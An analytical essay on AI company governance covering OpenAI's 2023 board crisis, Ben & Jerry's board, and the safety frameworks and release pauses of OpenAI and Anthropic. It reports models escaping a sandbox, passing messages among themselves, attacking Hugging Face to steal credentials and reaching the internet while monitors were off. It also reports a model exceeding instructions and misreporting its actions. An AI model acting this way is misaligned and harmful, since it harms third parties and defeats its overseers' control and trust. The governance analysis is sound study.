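The board formally had complete control. Investors in OpenAI's for-profit company could not vote for directors. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the operating company, but had no board seat. The six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation.

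The Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter pieced the events together from press reports. At noon on Friday 17 November, the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

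Over the weekend Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own senior managers pressed the board to bring Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That position was legally defensible, since OpenAI had warned its investors in writing that the mission came before profit.

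On Sunday the board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

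The board gave in on 22 November, and Altman became chief executive again. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the new board. Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The employees' threat was credible because they had little to lose by leaving. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Staying under the old board could have cost them a lot of money. Thrive was due to lead a sale in which employees could cash in shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the company would hardly have fetched that price without its leaders. The sale went ahead after Altman returned. Money was probably not the employees' only motive, since the board had told them almost nothing about its reasons for firing Altman,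 and many of them trusted him.

A safety order can also increase risk if it provokes a walkout. In the earlier release example, a three-month delay cuts the risk of serious harm from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose there is a probability s that the engineers leave in protest and release the same model at a less careful company, where the risk would be 2%. The expected risk after ordering the delay is then 0.2% × (1 − s) + 2% × s, which exceeds the original 1% once s passes about 44%. Above that point, even a board that cared only about safety would have to let the release go ahead.

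### Why the board acted

The directors said publicly that they dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made it harder for them to do their job. In a memo to staff, they linked the decision to the mission but did not mention a safety dispute. Many accounts nevertheless describe the dismissal as a clash between a safety-minded board and a commercial chief executive.

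According to press reports, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards, and Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors' motive for firing Altman apparently included concern about his haste and lack of openness in selling products. They concede that the directors may have had other reasons, and perhaps just did not like him.

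Shear, whom the old board had chosen, said publicly at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI never published the full findings, and the new board had reason to want the matter closed. Shear had no such reason, so his statement is better evidence. In 2026 former directors testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino.

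The best-supported explanation is therefore that the directors stopped believing what their chief executive told them. A board that cannot trust management's information cannot judge whether a model is safe to release. But no dangerous model was waiting for approval that week, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a board blocked the release of one.

Both sides came to doubt boards like this one. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves and called for outside regulation, noting that senior safety staff had left after Altman's return. Fried told Gioino that the directors had put investors at risk and achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and the people most worried about safety left. Fried called for giving investors a way to remove the guardians.

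### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

The independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 had much narrower powers than OpenAI's. Independent directors held nine of its eleven seats. They elected one another and could be removed only at the request of a majority of them. The contracts gave the board primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and let it block uses of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported.

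For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes privately. The board says, for example, that it stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. The Israeli licensee kept selling there because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on location. A year later the board decided to announce that the licence would not be renewed.

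Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's controlled the website and added a sentence to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors had the power to make the decision but not to control the wording of the announcement, so they had to tell NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

After Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights in 2022, the directors sued. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to make two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups and to buy from Palestinian almond farmers. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and statements about Gaza. In June 2025, after a dispute over an audit, Unilever stopped giving the Ben & Jerry's Foundation about $5 million a year.

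As Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025, the new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, rewrote Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A retroactive nine-year term limit removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, although the contracts had seemed to rule out removal. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

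The directors challenged the changes in court. In August 2026 a federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He let several other claims continue. The founders of an AI safety body should therefore give the body its own right to sue. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position than those directors because it is a party to the contract that contains the safety committee's veto.

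Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, found through a search firm, with backgrounds in civil rights and social justice. It also plans to replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026) that the appointments were improper, in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. The company says they follow the merger agreement.

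Whether Ben & Jerry's kept its mission depends on how the mission is defined. In Food Processing's *Ben & Jerry’s Shows its New Social Activism* (2026), the company points to its recent campaigns, including criticism of the Trump administration over postal voting. Cohen judges it by whether the brand will still take stands that not everybody likes. The founders have discussed a buyout that would give employees shares, but Magnum says the brand is not for sale, according to Dnews' Greek report *Ben & Jerry’s*.

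### The Harvard comparison

Fried and Reiter compare these cases with Anthropic's in a paper that Gioino covered in Fortune on 1 June 2026. They use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will harm both investors and their own mission. They think this risk depends on how far the guardians' purpose differs from the investors' and on whether investors can remove the guardians.

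| Company | Guardians' purpose | Investors' power to remove them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's from 2000 | Social mission and brand | None in the contracts; the owner changed the bylaws in 2025 | The guardians lost the dispute and their seats |
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | The mission alone | None | The guardians lost their seats in 2023 |
| OpenAI since 2025 | The mission alone on safety; a balance elsewhere | They can remove some company directors, but the Foundation names the replacements | No public clash so far |
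| Anthropic before its listing | Mission, profit and affected people | A supermajority could end the Trust | No public clash |

They contrast all three with Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where the controlling trust or foundation needs dividends to fund its own work and so has much the same interests as other stockholders.

Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's guardians will soon act as the board did in 2023. The new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Rivals have also caught up, which lowers the public benefit of holding OpenAI back. Fried and Reiter expect the risk of a repeat to grow over the decades, but they expect few companies to copy the model. Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati did not adopt it at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

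The paper is persuasive about how guardians lose but weaker on how much harm guardians do. More than 30 US states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, which explains much of the damage to Unilever. No comparable laws punish AI companies for caution. The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 might have left anyway. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

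Fried and Reiter also assume that investors would not remove Anthropic's guardians if humanity were really in danger. But investors would judge that danger while losing money from the delay. Since the listing, control over the Trust has passed mostly to the founders and employees.

### Staff shares, customers and computing contracts

Giving guardians the votes does not stop other people from pushing for profit. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, calls people with large claims on a company's future profits "superstakeholders". It predicts that they will pull OpenAI and Anthropic toward profit regardless of their charters, because AI companies depend heavily on scarce staff and on the resources of large technology companies.

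Investors can also press for change before they hand over money. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank made new funding for OpenAI conditional on removing the profit cap, which OpenAI did in 2025.

Computing contracts create a slower kind of pressure. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (CNA), a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, lists how much Anthropic expected, as of September 2026, to spend with six partners.

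| Partner | Planned spending | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Only if a party defaults |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No; it pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No; it pays any shortfall |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Terms not reported |

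Anthropic's firm commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. The company blacked out the combined figure in its first public filing, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains. Estimates near $800 billion also include money it may never have to spend.

Anthropic must make its unavoidable payments whether it releases a model or waits, so the contracts do not raise the $600 million cost of the delay in the example, but they do reduce the number of such delays it can afford. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Customers already want more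 computing power than Anthropic can supply, so it could use spare machines to serve existing models during a delay, which would ease some of the pressure.

Customers can leave much faster than suppliers. About 250 organisations spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and many customers pay only for what they use. In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue grew by 45%, well below its earlier pace. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. A board that delays a model has to expect some large customers to try a competitor's.

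Google, Amazon and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, buy and resell its models, and build competing ones. Anthropic warns investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. AMD also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. A partner that disliked a safety delay could offer worse terms on the next contract without casting a vote or giving a reason.

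### What helps a board hold out

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the financial pressure on them to avoid delays. In February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, each founder's stake was worth about $7 billion. A delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost a founder $700 million on paper, but only $140 million of that would have come from the 20% they planned to keep. Charities would have lost the other $560 million, so a founder who cares about them would still have some reason to avoid the delay. Employees who have made no such pledge would bear their whole loss.

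Nonvoting stock limits the power Google and Amazon have over Anthropic as investors, but it does much less to limit their leverage as suppliers. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff put enough pressure on the board to reinstate Sam Altman. Anthropic's use of chips from four makers probably protects it better, because no single supplier can shut it down.

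Cash gives a board time, and Anthropic had about $131 billion before it went public. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of roughly $67 billion a year and computing cost $103 billion a year, the reserve would cover the gap for about three and a half years. That estimate excludes salaries and other costs, as well as the money the company raised in November. Anthropic could therefore survive a long delay to one model, but not an indefinite halt to growth while its contracts continued.

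A board could also prepare for a conflict by negotiating contracts that let the company postpone payments while an independent committee holds back a release. Suppliers would charge for this, though xAI's 90-day notice suggests that some will accept flexible terms. The board could also tell staff in advance what would justify stopping a model, so that they do not first hear the reasons from the managers it has overruled.

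## From the board's duty to the decision to release

Directors meet occasionally, but staff decide every day what to train, which tests to run and whether to stop a run that is going wrong. A board's duty affects those decisions only if someone turns it into instructions. Frontier AI companies do this mainly through safety frameworks, public documents that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests models, lists oversight, a procedure for updates and conditions for halting development among the features these documents share.

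### Who decides under each framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. In biology, a model is "High" if it can help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

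The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff whom OpenAI's leaders appoint for one-year terms, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. The SSC can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on its released models and its riskiest internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

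| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can step in | The SSC and the board | The board; the Trust must also approve in one case |
| Who can change the document | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board, after consulting the Trust |
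| When development must stop | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | In two situations that depend on rivals |

When Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trustees must approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026 the trustees can also demand an outside review of a report, and they approve the choice of reviewers. But Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, so a model can reach customers before the trustees vote on the report that covers it. Anthropic's own experts draft the report and the two officers approve it, so the company has some control over how much it appears to rely on the comparison with rivals.

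Neither framework requires the chief executive to ignore revenue. OpenAI's mission-only rule requires the directors of its public benefit corporation to do so, but OpenAI's framework leaves the ordinary release decision to an officer. The rule would govern that decision more reliably if the framework also included it.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain calls it "watered-down". The framework does not require development to halt at the top risk tier. It mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, and it says only that the company "may" consult external experts.

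The criticism is fair on those points, but the newer document is stricter on others. Its threshold is a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion, which is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks covered, and it has no clause that relaxes safeguards because of a rival. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to it, and the SSC sees the important ones.

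OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but SB 53 penalties attach to the newer framework. OpenAI's strictest promise, to halt development at Critical, is therefore in the older document, which the state is less able to enforce. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that it contains nothing binding on the models Anthropic uses internally.

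### What Anthropic has loosened

Until February 2026 Anthropic promised not to train or release models unless it had adequate safeguards. In the largest of several changes, it then replaced that promise with plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

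| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full rounds of tests, instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger |
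| February 2026 | No general promise to stop until safeguards are adequate | The least careful developers would set the pace |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some details are too sensitive for a growing company |

Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, which it concedes in the policy "has not yet arisen". It says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but that permits its officers to stop without obliging them to. Its new published safety goals are also "not hard commitments". In return, outsiders get regular reports on overall risk, and the Trust has gained some powers.

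### Clauses that depend on rivals

If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

Suppose OpenAI normally accepts a 0.5% risk of serious harm and a rival releases a model with a 3% risk. OpenAI could move to 1% and still accept only a third of the rival's risk. OpenAI itself would judge whether the extra half point is a "meaningful" increase. If a third company had the same clause, it could then cite either of the other two. The requirement to stay more protective slows this decline in safety standards but doesn't stop it, because the reference point is always the least careful company.

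Anthropic's clauses do the opposite, committing it to delay in favourable conditions. They apply to models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model is careful, it will delay until it matches their care.

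Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies in the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The policy is firmest when caution requires the least sacrifice.

### Safety cases and the staff who write them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026 and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions under the SSC's oversight, so the committee does not necessarily see each one.

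Anthropic's reports have a similar form. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through numbered claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Readers can challenge each claim separately. But if a conclusion needs three independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

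Outsiders have begun to check OpenAI's cases. Under one of the four agreements OpenAI signed with evaluators in November, Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

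Most evidence still comes from employees, so their incentives matter. None of the three frameworks has a rule on pay, and staff who own shares lose money when a delay lowers the company's value. A company could pay the people who review releases in cash and base their bonuses on the problems they find.

Anthropic's protections for staff who object are more detailed than OpenAI's. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer go to a board member. The company promises not to retaliate, gives the board quarterly updates, and bars non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But the policy includes no channel to the trustees, who are best placed to act on a complaint about the whole leadership. At OpenAI, any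 employee can raise a concern under a company policy and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In spring 2026, models that OpenAI was training found a way out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to Not For Private Gain, which pieced together the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures, staff made several decisions before the attack in July.

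In May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board but did not grasp what it meant. In June, staff advised that a suspicious test did not need to stop. After the agents crashed a server in July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board as a side effect, and then resumed its hacking tests. The agents found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet.

About 700 agents then took part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

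Each of these decisions was about safety, though they look like matters for engineers. The published accounts do not show that anyone took them to the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC at the time. The Preparedness Framework gave the engineers little reason to, because its rule on halting development applies only at Critical, and OpenAI did not conclude until 7 August that any model might have reached that level. OpenAI has also admitted that the automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

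In June, OpenAI staff let a suspicious test continue because nothing clearly required them to stop it. The company has since changed its rules. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the workload it watches, which is a continuing expense. Instructions like these probably do more than any purpose clause to make staff act on a board's duty.

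### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in hacking.

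The framework explains part of this, because a Critical finding was supposed to halt development until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI stopped some work and let the rest continue under new controls, without first revising the framework. Not For Private Gain says the company was improvising. Public pressure and prudence are enough to explain what the framework does not, since news of the attack was four weeks old and a second attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws.

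Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic disagreed about the need for a pause, arguing that its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require one. But Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model in training used a gap in the network settings to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a control room that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to ITHome, a Chinese news site.

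No published threshold clearly required an 11-day halt after such a small breach. OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage by halting, which counts against a purely commercial motive. But Florida was asking a judge that month to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, so continuing would have been risky too. If the SSC ordered the halt, it would be the best evidence yet that the mission-only rule works, but OpenAI presents the halt as the company's own decision.

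### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model exceeded its instructions, was less truthful than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, so OpenAI gave up something customers would have valued.

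Business prudence explains this decision best. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities but not for how often a model misleads its users. On television, Altman called the decision the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also gave up little, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train new versions from the same base model. Still, the decision shows that safety staff could stop a launch by reporting bad test results.

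Two months later, Anthropic itself delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company first wanted stronger protection for its model files and higher alignment standards, and moved dozens of staff to security and monitoring. Its policy did not obviously require the delay. Pressure may have played a part, since campaigners including the physicist Max Tegmark had criticised the company that month for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The shares were up 8% when the news came out, which suggests investors can tolerate a short delay.

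### Whether a company can hold back alone

Both companies say that restraint is a collective action problem, meaning that each would accept a limit if the others did but would lose by accepting it alone. In the release example, suppose two companies each have a model with a 1% risk of serious harm, which a three-month delay would cut to 0.2%. Of the $600 million that a delay costs, $500 million is business lost to the other company. The table shows the first company's gain or loss, compared with both releasing now, and the chance that at least one model causes the harm.

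| | Rival releases now | Rival delays |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases now | $0; risk about 2% | Gains $500 million; risk about 1.2% |
| Company delays | Loses $600 million; risk about 1.2% | Loses $100 million; risk about 0.4% |

The company earns $600 million more by releasing, whatever the rival does. If both delay, each loses only $100 million and the risk falls by four-fifths. An agreement to delay would therefore make caution much cheaper, but each company would still gain $600 million by breaking it.

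The table also weakens the claim that acting alone is pointless, since one company's delay cuts the total risk from about 2% to 1.2%. Anthropic needs the stronger premise that a pause would make rivals more dangerous or leave it without the influence to restrain them. That might be true of a pause lasting years, but it is hard to believe of one lasting weeks. In 2026 both companies stopped for weeks and remained at the frontier.

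Anthropic's public position has changed during the year. In August it saw no need to pause. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anthropic's October prospectus still treated slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together, and the six-week delay goes a little further.

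### The proposals for shared limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, in a post quoted by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that it asked other laboratories to make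 the same commitment.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It equals 1/p, where p is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to each correct next word. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words, and lower is better. Developers can calculate it with little computation, but the result depends on the text. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check the figures. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

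The proposal also leaves out where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance and what would happen to a company that broke it. In the example, a company could gain $600 million by cheating, so these omissions matter more than the choice of yardstick. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. It might verify compliance, but it would be checking the companies that founded it.

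Amodei proposed a law instead, a few hours before Altman and Brockman published. Under it, public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. A law would bind companies that refuse to join an agreement, and it would reduce the risk that rivals breach antitrust rules by jointly holding back products. A director who favours delay could also point to an order that applies to competitors, instead of asking colleagues to accept the whole $600 million loss for a duty that only their company has.
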